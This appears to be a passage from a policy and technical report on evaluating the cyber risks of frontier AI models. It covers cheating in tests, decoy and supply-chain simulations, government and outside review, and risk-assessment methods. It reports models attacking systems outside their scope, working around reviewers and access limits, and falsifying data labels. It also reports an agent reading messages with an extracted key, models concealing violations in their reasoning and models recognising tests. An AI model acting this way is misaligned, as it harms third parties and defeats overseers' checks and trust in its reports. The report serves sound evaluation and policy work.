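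The rates combine offences of very different seriousness, such as searching the web for a published solution and attacking a system that is not the target. A rate of 14.1% therefore does not mean that one run in seven would endanger outsiders. In one serious case, a configuration error made the task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. AISI thinks this could have worked if those systems had been less secure.

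Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with model capability, which AISI attributes to differences in training. Evaluators also can't safely infer a model's behavior from that of a related model. Mythos Preview had the lowest cheating rate in the study, yet Mythos 5 took most of the unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

Asking a model afterwards what it did is not a reliable check. The models did not consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Reading their written reasoning helps only partly. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the violation in 40% of cases.

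### Simulated supply-chain attacks

A supply-chain attack reaches its victim through software the victim relies on, as the Mythos 5 agent attempted with the open-source project. AISI built a simulation to see whether Astra would also attempt one, and ran it with Astra's cyber classifiers switched off. AISI gave Astra a difficult cyber challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other language models generated the responses to Astra's actions, so it could not reach any real system.

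The published results differ. In its system card of 3 September, OpenAI reports that Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12.0%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in two of 500 (0.4%) after AISI edited the instructions to rule it out more explicitly. According to Help Net Security's account of AISI's own post of 28 September, Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5.

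Counting only completed attacks is a strict measure. OpenAI's count of 60 follows a list of several malicious actions, so it may include attacks that Astra did not finish. A looser definition should produce a higher figure, but OpenAI's is much lower than AISI's, so the two results probably come from different runs or a different mix of scenarios. AISI was still doing follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the system card. Neither figure is a general rate for Astra, and only AISI's comes with a comparison to older models.

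The effect of the instructions is clearer, because both counts in the system card come from the same source. Stating the scope more explicitly cut the behaviour by a factor of about 30. But at a rate of 0.4%, an evaluator who ran 1,000 such tests would still expect about four attacks, so clear instructions can't replace isolation.

Astra often asked for permission before it acted, while Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. It received an automated reply saying to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. If a person had been answering, Astra's requests might have prevented many of the attacks.

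### OpenAI's decoy targets

For a test based on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI took some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted a second copy of the secret string in a nearby system that the model had no permission to attack. Reaching this copy took about as much work as solving one of the easier ExploitGym tasks, so a model stuck on the original task could get the string more easily by attacking the off-limits system.

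At maximum reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on a decoy in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, although it solved the assigned task in only 1.3% of runs and so had good reason to look for a shortcut. OpenAI's announcement of 1 September gives Sol's figure as 56%, which is either rounded or updated. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes a third figure, from OpenAI's launch announcement, in which Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time. That figure may refer to other settings or another version of the test. Astra's rate is zero in all three sets of figures.

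OpenAI did not train Astra on decoys of this kind but penalized cheating and unauthorized actions in other tasks, so the result is some evidence that Astra learned to avoid such behavior more generally. However, the result covers only two planted services, and a model that never attacked them in these runs might still do so occasionally. OpenAI added more about these limits to its system card on 9 September.

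### Is Astra better aligned?

OpenAI calls Astra its most aligned model to date. It bases this on the decoy test and on tests in which an automated reviewer blocks an action or the model runs into an access restriction. It also replayed 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to its coding agent and counted serious unwanted actions, such as deleting data without approval. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, contributed a simulated research task in which a model could falsify data labels.

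| Test | Run by | What it counts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy targets | OpenAI | Attacks on planted systems | 55.4% | 0% |
| Blocked actions | OpenAI | Attempts to get past an automated reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Access restrictions | OpenAI | Attempts to work around a restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Replayed coding tasks | OpenAI | Serious unwanted actions | 0.135% | 0.063% |
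| Data labels | Apollo Research | Runs with falsified labels | 36% | 0.17% |
| Supply-chain simulation | AISI | Completed attacks outside the scope | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Astra does better in every row except the last. One of the favourable results comes from outside OpenAI, so independent tests do not all contradict the company. But the last row most resembles what went wrong at AISI in July, and Socket criticizes OpenAI for leaving that result out of the launch announcement.

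Part of the gap in AISI's test may be due to skill. A supply-chain attack takes many steps, so a weaker model that tries just as often will complete fewer attacks. Skill probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because AISI also found that Astra carried out a range of unsanctioned attack activities at a higher rate than the older models. Someone who has to contain the model may care more about how often it completes attacks than about why.

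On the replayed tasks, which are closest to ordinary work, Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol received 73. But Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a service's secret key and used it to read messages without asking first.

The evidence supports OpenAI's claim for coding and office work and for the planted decoys, but not for hard cyber tasks in which the internet appears to be available and the rules do not mention it.

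### What cheating does to a capability score

A model that solves 30 of 100 tasks legitimately and gets the answers to ten more by cheating will score 40% unless someone checks how it got them. AISI manually reviews the records behind its published capability results and, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating remains in those results. This assurance depends on the reviewers' ability to spot cheating, and the reviews delay publication. AISI notes that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

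If a model gets an answer by breaking into the system that runs the test, it has failed the assigned task but shown that it can break into that system. An evaluator should leave the answer out of the benchmark score but still count the break-in as evidence of the model's ability and conduct.

Cheating can also make a score too low. A model that spends its budget attacking a decoy has less left for the assigned problem, which it might have solved with more time.

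### When a model recognizes a test

Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they are probably being tested. Apollo saw this in 50.6% of Astra's samples at maximum reasoning effort. The rate was 41.1% at the next setting down, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Apollo had only three days for its evaluation, and concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour are not substantial evidence either way.

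Astra falsified labels 17 times in 10,000 runs, but its rate could be much higher in runs it didn't recognize as tests. Suppose it never falsified labels when it recognized the test. If it recognized half of the runs, all 17 falsifications would come from the other 5,000, a rate of 0.34%, which is still low. If it recognized 99% of the runs, mostly without writing so, the rate in the remaining 100 would be 17%. The observed result can't distinguish between these cases, and nobody can measure unspoken recognition directly.

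Written reasoning is also becoming less informative. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than Sol does, and is less likely to include incriminating information. So if Astra does not mention a test, that is only weak evidence that it has not noticed one.

OpenAI's replayed tasks reduce the problem because they start from real work. When an AI judge had to pick the real record from a pair, it chose the replay 42.6% of the time, not far from the 50% expected from guessing. Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model had shown such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is better evidence than a low rate in an obviously artificial test, although the exclusion accounts only for awareness that the models put into words.

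A test environment can reveal who is running it. In April, AISI described how OpenClaw, an open-source agent running in an isolated environment on AISI's research platform, worked out the institute's name and the identity of a human operator, despite initial countermeasures.

Recognizing a test does not always improve behaviour, and a model can be wrong about what is real. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent judged it more likely that "GitHub is genuinely real", but the agent still seems to have concluded that the developers it dealt with were part of the exercise. The model in Irregular's test appears to have made a similar mistake about a website.

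This makes AISI's supply-chain results harder to interpret. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes it correctly identified inaccuracies in them. If Astra attacks only when it has good reason to think nobody can be hurt, the results overstate the danger. But the Mythos 5 case shows that a model can treat real people as fictional, so a model that attacks only targets it believes are fake could still harm real people.

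### Making the tests safer

AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access for each test. It is adding network controls to its cyber ranges, along with monitoring that can block an action during a test, so that containment does not depend on the model's compliance. It also checks more carefully that each task has a permitted solution, because several of these cases involved impossible tasks.

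OpenAI announced a review of how its outside partners test its models. The review covers who approves internet access or reduced safeguards, how partners handle login credentials, when they must stop a test, and how quickly they must report an incident.

These precautions can make a test less informative. A model without internet access can't download a tool that a real attacker would use, and if a monitor stops a run early, evaluators may not learn how far the model would have got. Leaving the safeguards on would make a test safer, but it would measure the safeguards as well as the model. Isolation is usually the better compromise, because evaluators can supply common tools in advance. In the Zero Energy tests, which AISI ran offline, the router error affected only the test result.

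## Review by governments and outside testers before release

AISI and Irregular can test an unreleased model only if its developer gives them access. The developer usually also decides which version they test and for how long. If the testers find something alarming, they can tell the developer, and sometimes the public, but they can't stop the release.

### Who gets the models

The AI Security Institute (AISI) began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Kyle (2025), then the UK's technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the new name reflected a focus on risks with security implications, including cyberattacks. The institute had about 100 staff in May 2026, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and tech companies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). When they find a problem, they tell the developer, which tries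 to fix it and reports back. AISI gets its access through voluntary agreements and "is not a regulator itself", according to a paper published by UK Parliament.

CAISI, its American counterpart, is part of the Commerce Department. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let it test their models. Google, Microsoft and xAI did the same in May 2026, by which time CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations (Reuters, *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*). Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none. The agreements also allow tests in classified environments (The Decoder, *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*), and specialists from other agencies can take part through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce (News Ghana, *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*).

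CAISI has far fewer resources than this role suggests. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. Its director lost the job within days in April, and his replacement resigned a few months later. By August, members of Congress were asking why it had stopped publishing its assessments. In November, two former officials said that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the findings, while others think the connection could bring the centre more money and attention. (The government has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.)

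Private firms such as Irregular work by agreement with the developer, which can limit their access or stop using them. A firm with few possible clients has a reason to avoid upsetting them. Its findings can still be useful, and Irregular did publish its conclusion that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems.

### The federal review that Astra went through

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the main role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles US signals intelligence. The process has four steps:

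1. The NSA and other agencies develop a classified benchmark of cyber ability and set a threshold on it.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model in development reaches the threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

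All of this is voluntary, and the order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence. An earlier version set a 90-day review window. The White House postponed the signing in May over worries about American competitiveness, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, and the final order cut the window to 30 days. The 30 days end when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, so in a staged launch the government could have the model well over a month before the public does. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, advise developers to consider whether their release schedules leave room for this early access.

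A White House official said on 3 August that the tests were final, but did not explain what they measured or how the government would report results (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026). The White House also would not disclose who had seen the framework (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), and by then a coalition from the left and right was calling for its release. The large developers had seen it in a preview that mostly left out open-source developers, according to Stan (*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, 2026).

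There is good reason to keep the test tasks secret, since models could train on published answers. But this doesn't justify hiding the rules on who reviews a model, when, and what happens afterwards.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards, since they don't take money from the developers and already have secure facilities. It also calls for public criteria for trusted partners. Adding an assessor would take time, which is a serious drawback when the whole window is 30 days.

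OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that Astra had gone through the voluntary review and that officials had asked for no changes to its safety measures, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws*. This is the developer's account of a review whose rules are secret, and it is weak evidence that the safeguards satisfied the government, because the order sets up a test of the model's abilities and does not mention approving safeguards.

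The review may also have been short. To last a full 30 days before the launch on 3 September, it would have had to start by 4 August, the day on which the White House had invited Anthropic to a meeting about the newly finished tests. Either the government had Astra for less than 30 days, or it started the review before it had finished presenting the process to developers. The second is possible, because Altman had visited the White House the week before to discuss the tests and his upcoming models.

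### How voluntary the US review is

In June, the US government briefly forced Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Mythos and Claude Fable models it had already released, according to Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes the measure as export restrictions. In a House of Lords debate that month, one member said Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to act (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

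The US government can therefore interrupt a release even though it has no licensing system for models. The order's ban on compulsory licensing applies only to its own section on frontier models and does not limit the government's other powers. Developers deciding whether to skip the review presumably know this. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form", which seems accurate.

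### The September accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord in which the companies pledged to police the risks of their own systems. The accord had few public deadlines until 3 December, when administration officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to have its own safety monitoring team and an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and they aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance.

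The accord's controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, so they could help prevent break-ins like the one at Hugging Face. But the published milestones do not require the auditor to test hacking ability or publish anything, and they give it no power to delay a release. Each company would also choose its own auditor.

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI also promised to use embedded third-party evaluators, meaning outsiders who work inside the laboratory. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the commitment in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI. An embedded evaluator could follow a model through training and internal use, whereas someone who receives the finished model shortly before launch sees neither. This matters most for a model that might reach OpenAI's Critical level, where the danger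 starts before release. The value of the promise depends on what the evaluators may see and whether the company can remove them, and no law settles either question.

### AISI's loss of early access

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to AISI, the first time it had left AISI out of its pre-release tests. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a member of Parliament that, according to Anthropic, no organization outside the US had access to the model (ITPro, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). But Ticong points out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic had also restricted Mythos 5 to selected US organizations and still let AISI test it.

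Three weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the White House's cyber office had asked both companies to withhold the new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that the policy applied to every new frontier model. Weeks earlier, however, AISI had tested Astra before its public release. US officials may have finished testing Astra first, or they may not have applied the policy consistently.

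On 12 October, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not name the others. Infosecurity Magazine describes this as the end of a US block on testers abroad. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes only a reported request to two companies, and says ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. The evidence better supports a request, which the companies could in principle have refused, than a block.

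AISI's announcement came after Google released Argon to a vetted group of security experts on 30 September, but before the general release. By 10 November, AISI was also running GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. Narayan was cautious about how long this would last, saying that a country that relies on someone else's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### What the law requires

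Some laws do create duties, though they mostly require the developer to assess its own model.

| Law or code | Tests | Publication | Outside review | From |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The developer must evaluate its most capable general-purpose models, including with adversarial tests | Documentation goes to the regulator, not the public | No routine audit, but the European Commission can evaluate a model itself | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
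| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Covers large-scale cyberattacks by name | Summaries, where needed to reduce risk | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | No specific test; the developer must follow its own framework | Framework, plus a risk summary for each new model | None required, but the developer must disclose how far outsiders took part | January 2026 |
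| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | Framework | None required | January 2027 |

Developers can follow the EU's Code to show that they comply with the Act. The Code allows a developer to go without independent evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it looked for qualified evaluators and found none. Under the Act, the Commission, unlike AISI and CAISI, can require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, but developers don't need the Commission's approval before each launch.

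California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. For cyberattacks, it covers a model that acts without meaningful human oversight. A model that guides a novice through an attack could therefore fall outside the definition, although several companies have thresholds for this kind of help.

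The state laws may not last in their present form. Pillsbury (2026) describes a bipartisan draft in Congress that would temporarily override certain state AI laws. In Britain, Narayan promised to amend a cybersecurity bill to cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. The changes he described would help after something goes wrong, but would not give AISI a right to test models beforehand.

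### How an outside finding reaches the decision

Outside testers have no vote at OpenAI, so their influence depends a lot on when their results arrive. Apollo had three days with Astra. A run of Zero Energy took Astra a median of 42.6 hours, so three days would be enough for one run, and 30 days for 16 runs back to back. Testers can run several copies at once, but they also need time to read the records and to repeat the work if they find a mistake in the setup.

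A tight schedule can limit the evidence available to the public at launch, as AISI's supply-chain simulation shows. OpenAI's system card, published on launch day, included early results from the simulation, but AISI published its comparison with older models 25 days later. Someone deciding on 3 September whether to use Astra could see that it sometimes attacked outside its permitted scope, but not that it completed such attacks far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

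A staged release lets a developer act on findings that arrive too late for the first stage. Google said it would gather feedback from Argon's first testers before making the model widely available. This works only if Google is prepared to delay the wider release.

Test results also depend on which version of the model is tested. AISI found that a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed a cyber range that the earlier one could not. If a developer continues training a model after the outside tests, the results apply to an earlier version, so the developer needs evidence that the additional training did not make the model much more dangerous.

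Developers and testers also disagree about what tests without safeguards show. After AISI's incident in July, Anthropic and OpenAI objected that the test conditions did not represent normal use, while AISI called such tests routine, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekanın aldatma yetenekleri güvenlik testlerinde yeni bir seviyeye ulaştı*. The developers are right that the results do not show what an ordinary customer would encounter. But a release decision also has to account for jailbreaks, stolen weights and the developer's own internal use, where a test with safeguards on could be badly misleading.

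Not all test results are made public. AISI and Irregular publish at least some of theirs, CAISI had stopped publishing by the summer, and the NSA's assessments are classified, although the order lets agencies share them with developers "as appropriate". A developer may therefore know of a government finding that its customers and rivals do not. Developers also report outside tests, as Google does in the external testing sections of *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Because developers choose which results to include, it helps if the tester can publish its own account, as AISI did with the supply-chain attacks.

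### Voluntary or mandatory

The voluntary system has given governments considerable access to models. CAISI has carried out dozens of evaluations under it, some on unreleased models. Classified testing lets intelligence agencies use knowledge that developers lack about real attackers and vulnerable systems. A company that risked being refused a licence might share as little as possible and dispute every unfavourable result. A test written into law could also be saturated long before legislators changed it.

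Testers can lose access to models for reasons unrelated to safety. After the Mythos 5.1 episode, Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI, argued that an institute dependent on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that testing should be compulsory (The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). Preston Byrne, a lawyer, suggested that Britain would get earlier access if it regulated online speech less. His remark supports Newton-Rex's argument, perhaps unintentionally, because speech rules don't affect whether a model can break into a power company. The Next Web said that withholding one model might have been a single decision and not a policy. Politico's report later that month made this less plausible, although it identified the White House as the obstacle, not Anthropic. A British law could require tests before a model goes on sale in Britain, but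 it couldn't stop the US government from restricting exports of the model.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, made an intermediate proposal to require large developers to pass a security review before they could receive government contracts, according to CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*. The requirement would apply to companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing power to train frontier models, or earn at least $500 million a year from AI. This would give the reviewers some leverage without a general licence, though least over companies that have already lost government business. Anthropic was in that position at the time, because the administration was phasing out its tools in a dispute over military use, as Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports.

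The group wanted CAISI to take charge of writing the requirements and a new permanent office in the Commerce Department to enforce them. Reviewing every frontier model properly would take much more than CAISI's $10 million a year. If the reviewers had less, requiring developers by law to wait for a verdict could delay releases without producing much better evidence.

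## Methods for combining results into one risk assessment

A developer deciding whether to release a model may have benchmark scores from its own staff, a cyber range result from AISI, a report from a private testing firm and a list of jailbreaks. These can conflict, as OpenAI's and Irregular's findings on hardened targets did for Astra. Someone has to turn them into one judgement about risk, whether by setting a fixed score that triggers action, asking a panel of experts, writing a safety case or building a probability model. Each of these methods gives a misleading answer if the results are not comparable.

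### Making results comparable

Cybench is a set of 40 CTF tasks from professional competitions. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, cite a score of 12.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4o in May 2024. In Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), GPT-4o scores 17.5%, which is two more tasks solved. The lab used a version of the model from November 2024, gave it internet access and three chances to submit each answer, and stopped it after 30 messages. We can't tell from the two scores alone whether the newer version was better or the test was more generous.

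Before pooling two results, an assessor should check that these conditions match, or correct for the difference:

| Condition | What to check | What to do if it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Whether both tests used the same checkpoint | Retest, because later training may have added abilities |
| Safeguards | Whether refusals and classifiers were on | Keep the results apart, because they answer different questions |
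| Tools | Software around the model, debuggers, helper agents | Rerun with the better tools, or treat the weaker result as a minimum |
| Token budget | Limits on tokens, turns or time | Compare at a budget that both tests covered |
| Number of attempts | One attempt or the best of several | Recalculate from the results for each task |
| Network access | Offline or connected to the internet | Read the records for answers the model looked up |
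| Success rule | A crash, partial credit or a complete exploit | Grade both sets of records under one rule |

Some corrections require more data than the published average. A model that solves 40% of tasks on a single attempt could solve anywhere from 40% to about 92% with five attempts at each, depending on whether it always solves the same tasks or has a 40% chance of solving each one.

Averaging results from different setups is usually a mistake. If a model scores 10% with a budget of 30 messages and 60% with 2,000, the 35% average doesn't show what an attacker could achieve with either budget. The higher score matters more when assessing capability, provided it is valid, because an attacker can copy the better setup. For the same reason, the most successful jailbreak matters most when assessing safeguards.

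### A fixed score as the trigger

The simplest method is to choose a score in advance and act when a model reaches it. Shanghai AI Lab sorts models into three zones. A green model is suitable for routine deployment with monitoring, a yellow one needs stronger protection and controlled deployment, and the developer of a red one must suspend its development or deployment. In July 2025, the lab placed all 18 models it had tested in the green zone for cyber offence.

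It also gives each model a cyber "safety score", which is one minus the model's Cybench score, so less capable models score higher. DeepSeek-R1 solved 25% of the tasks and gets 0.75, while the small Llama-3.1-8b solved none and gets 1. The name is misleading, because a model that would help any criminal who asked still gets 1 if it is too weak to solve any of the tasks. OpenAI's o4-mini gets 0.775, almost the same as DeepSeek-R1, although anyone can download DeepSeek-R1 and remove its refusals, while OpenAI controls access to o4-mini.

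The laboratory found that more capable models had lower safety scores and concluded that capability inherently trades off against safety. The data support only the weaker conclusion that models with better general abilities also tend to be better at hacking puzzles. If "safety" is defined as failing those puzzles, it has to fall as models improve at them, whatever safeguards their developers add.

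A later edition of the report, by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), covers 13 newer models and expands the tests of autonomous attacks to 32 environments. Its overview table lists the experiments without the coloured zones. The researchers still use Cybench to judge how much a model could help a human attacker, and they note that models often succeed on the first try or fail to recover from an error. A limit on messages could hide improvement in recovering from errors.

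Triggers can also be based on how much a model helps an attacker. The first version of OpenAI's framework suggested treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled people's productivity on key cyber tasks (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*). OpenAI later dropped this figure. Magic, a developer of AI coding models, includes in its threshold a tenfold reduction in an expert attacker's cost of finding new zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure. These figures are more informative than puzzle scores, but testing them properly requires trials with human attackers, and such trials are rare.

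A fixed trigger is appealing because nobody can reinterpret it after seeing the result, but the result itself is uncertain. DeepSeek-R1 solved 10 of 40 tasks, with one run per task. If those tasks are a fair sample of similar ones, the 95% interval for its true rate runs from about 13% to 41%. If a yellow line were set at 30%, the test could not show whether the model was above or below it. Jackson and colleagues criticise yes-or-no cut-offs because a model just below the line is hardly safer than one just above it. A trigger is therefore more useful for deciding when to start a closer examination than for showing that none is needed.

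### Experts and the "cannot rule out" rule

A panel of experts can consider factors that a trigger ignores, such as a badly configured cyber range or a model that had memorized the answer. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does this job. It follows the company's practice of treating a model as over a threshold when OpenAI cannot rule that out, as with Astra in August. Shanghai AI Lab reasoned similarly about biology and chemistry. It could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone, but wanted detailed threat modelling before claiming more.

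The argument for this rule is that the two possible mistakes do unequal harm. Suppose that missing a dangerous model would do 19 times as much harm as adding unnecessary safeguards. If *p* is the probability that the model is over the threshold, the expected harm is 19*p* from doing nothing and 1 − *p* from adding safeguards. Adding safeguards is better whenever *p* is above 5%, so a developer can have good reason to add them to a model that is probably below the threshold.

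The rule also gives developers a reason to test thoroughly, because a lack of evidence counts against release. But "rule out" has no agreed meaning. One panel might rule out a threshold if the probability that the model has crossed it is 10%, while another might want 1%, and neither has to state its figure. The resulting label also doesn't show outsiders whether a panel saw clear signs of danger or merely lacked sufficient evidence of safety.

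Experts' estimates are not always consistent. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate how AI would change each part of a ransomware attack. One expert was given a baseline figure for an attack without AI, then gave a figure about a third as large for the same attack with AI, which suggests that they had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer no matter how difficult the tasks were that the AI could solve. The researchers also checked whether experts reported more uncertainty when their estimates were further from the group's average. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so some experts disagreed with their colleagues without becoming much less confident. This does not show that those experts were wrong, since the whole group could have been mistaken.

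A structured procedure can reduce some of these problems. In the study, each expert privately gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay in that range. The experts then discussed their reasons, and each revised their estimates alone. A safety panel could do the same, which would leave a record of where its members disagreed that a bare recommendation to deploy does not provide.

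### The argument that a model is not able to do harm

A safety case sets out an argument in writing, with evidence for each step, so that a reader can find the weak point. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, show how a developer could argue that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk because it lacks the necessary ability, even with no safeguards. The argument has five steps:

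1. **Claim.** Deploying the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. **Risk model.** The developer lists combinations of attacker, method and target. In the main example, the model would make someone with technical knowledge but no security training as effective as an apprentice in cybersecurity at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure.
3. **Proxy task.** Two sets of CTF tasks stand in for the attack, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. Each has a score that corresponds to an apprentice's skill.
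4. **Setting.** Testers decide whether the model works alone, with some human oversight or as an assistant to a person.
5. **Result.** The model does not bring the untrained attacker up to the apprentice's score.

These steps are sound only if the list of risk models covers the important dangers, the tasks resemble the real attack, and the testers have brought out the model's full ability. To keep the work manageable, the template starts with the easiest attacks that could cause unacceptable harm. A model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones, though this isn't certain because a model's abilities can be uneven.

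Nobody can list entirely new kinds of attack in advance, so Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. The most useful part of their template is the list of ways the argument could fail. Harm could happen faster than the developer can react, and a company has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product. Evaluators could choose tasks the model is unusually bad at. Attackers could have better prompts, tools or training data than the testers.

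The template treats each claim as either true or false, although its designers suggest attaching probabilities in future work. This would make a large difference because small doubts about each claim add up. If a conclusion depends on six independent claims and a developer is 95% confident in each, the chance that all six are true is only about 74%.

Once a model passes the tests, the developer can no longer cite failure on them as evidence of safety. Passing does not prove that the model is dangerous, since the tasks may be easier than a real attack. The developer could switch to harder tasks and argue that the model fails those. That is legitimate only if the easier attacks would do acceptable harm; otherwise, the developer is just raising the threshold each time a model reaches it.

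### When the argument has to rest on safeguards

Goemans and colleagues name two alternatives for a capable model. A developer can argue that the model cannot do harm given the safeguards around it, or that it will reliably behave well even when it could do harm. For a model like Astra, a convincing case would have to establish roughly the following:

- Attackers cannot get enough help to complete an attack, even if they spread the work over many harmless-looking requests.
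- The layers of protection do not all fail on the same requests.
- Criminals cannot pass as vetted defenders or take over their accounts.
- Nobody can steal the weights.
- The developer will find and fix new jailbreaks before they do severe harm.
- The model does not attack systems without being asked, or containment stops it when it tries.

Proving that safeguards will hold is much harder than proving inability. An inability argument needs to show only that the model lacks one skill that the attack requires and the attacker cannot supply. A safeguards argument has to cover every way around the protections, and attackers look for any that the developer missed. The evidence for safeguards also goes out of date faster, because a new jailbreak can become public within days, while a model's weights stay the same after release unless someone retrains it. Theft of the weights also defeats a safeguards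 argument, but not an inability argument.

Goemans and colleagues wrote their safety case template for deployment decisions, but they also expected safety cases to help with decisions to start or continue training. OpenAI proposed this use in September 2026. A safety case for training has an extra difficulty because the model's abilities are still changing, and test results show only what the tested checkpoint could do. To justify further training, the developer would have to show either that the model will stay below the threshold until the next test or that containment would hold if it did not.

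The evidence would come more from checks on isolation, monitoring and protection of the weights than from jailbreak tests. The first argument, that the model will stay below the threshold, also depends on a forecast. Smoothly rising scores would support such a forecast, but AISI's tests of two Mythos Preview checkpoints give reason for caution, because only the newer one could complete Cooling Tower.

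### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network gives its result as a probability, whereas safety cases and expert panels usually give theirs in words. The network is a diagram in which each node represents something uncertain, such as how well a model writes, and each arrow shows that one thing affects another. Every node has a table of probabilities for its possible states, given the states of the nodes that point to it. When new evidence about one node arrives, software recalculates the probabilities of the others.

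Jackson and colleagues illustrate this with phishing. Their diagram links a model's command of language and a company's email filters to the chance that an employee opens a malicious email. To simplify, and using two invented numbers, suppose there is a 60% chance that a model can write phishing emails as well as an expert, and that the filters let 10% of emails through. Jackson and colleagues cite a study in which 54% of people clicked on links in AI-written emails that matched experts' results, compared with 12% for traditional phishing emails. The chance that any one email gets a click is then 0.1 × (0.6 × 0.54 + 0.4 × 0.12), or about 3.7%.

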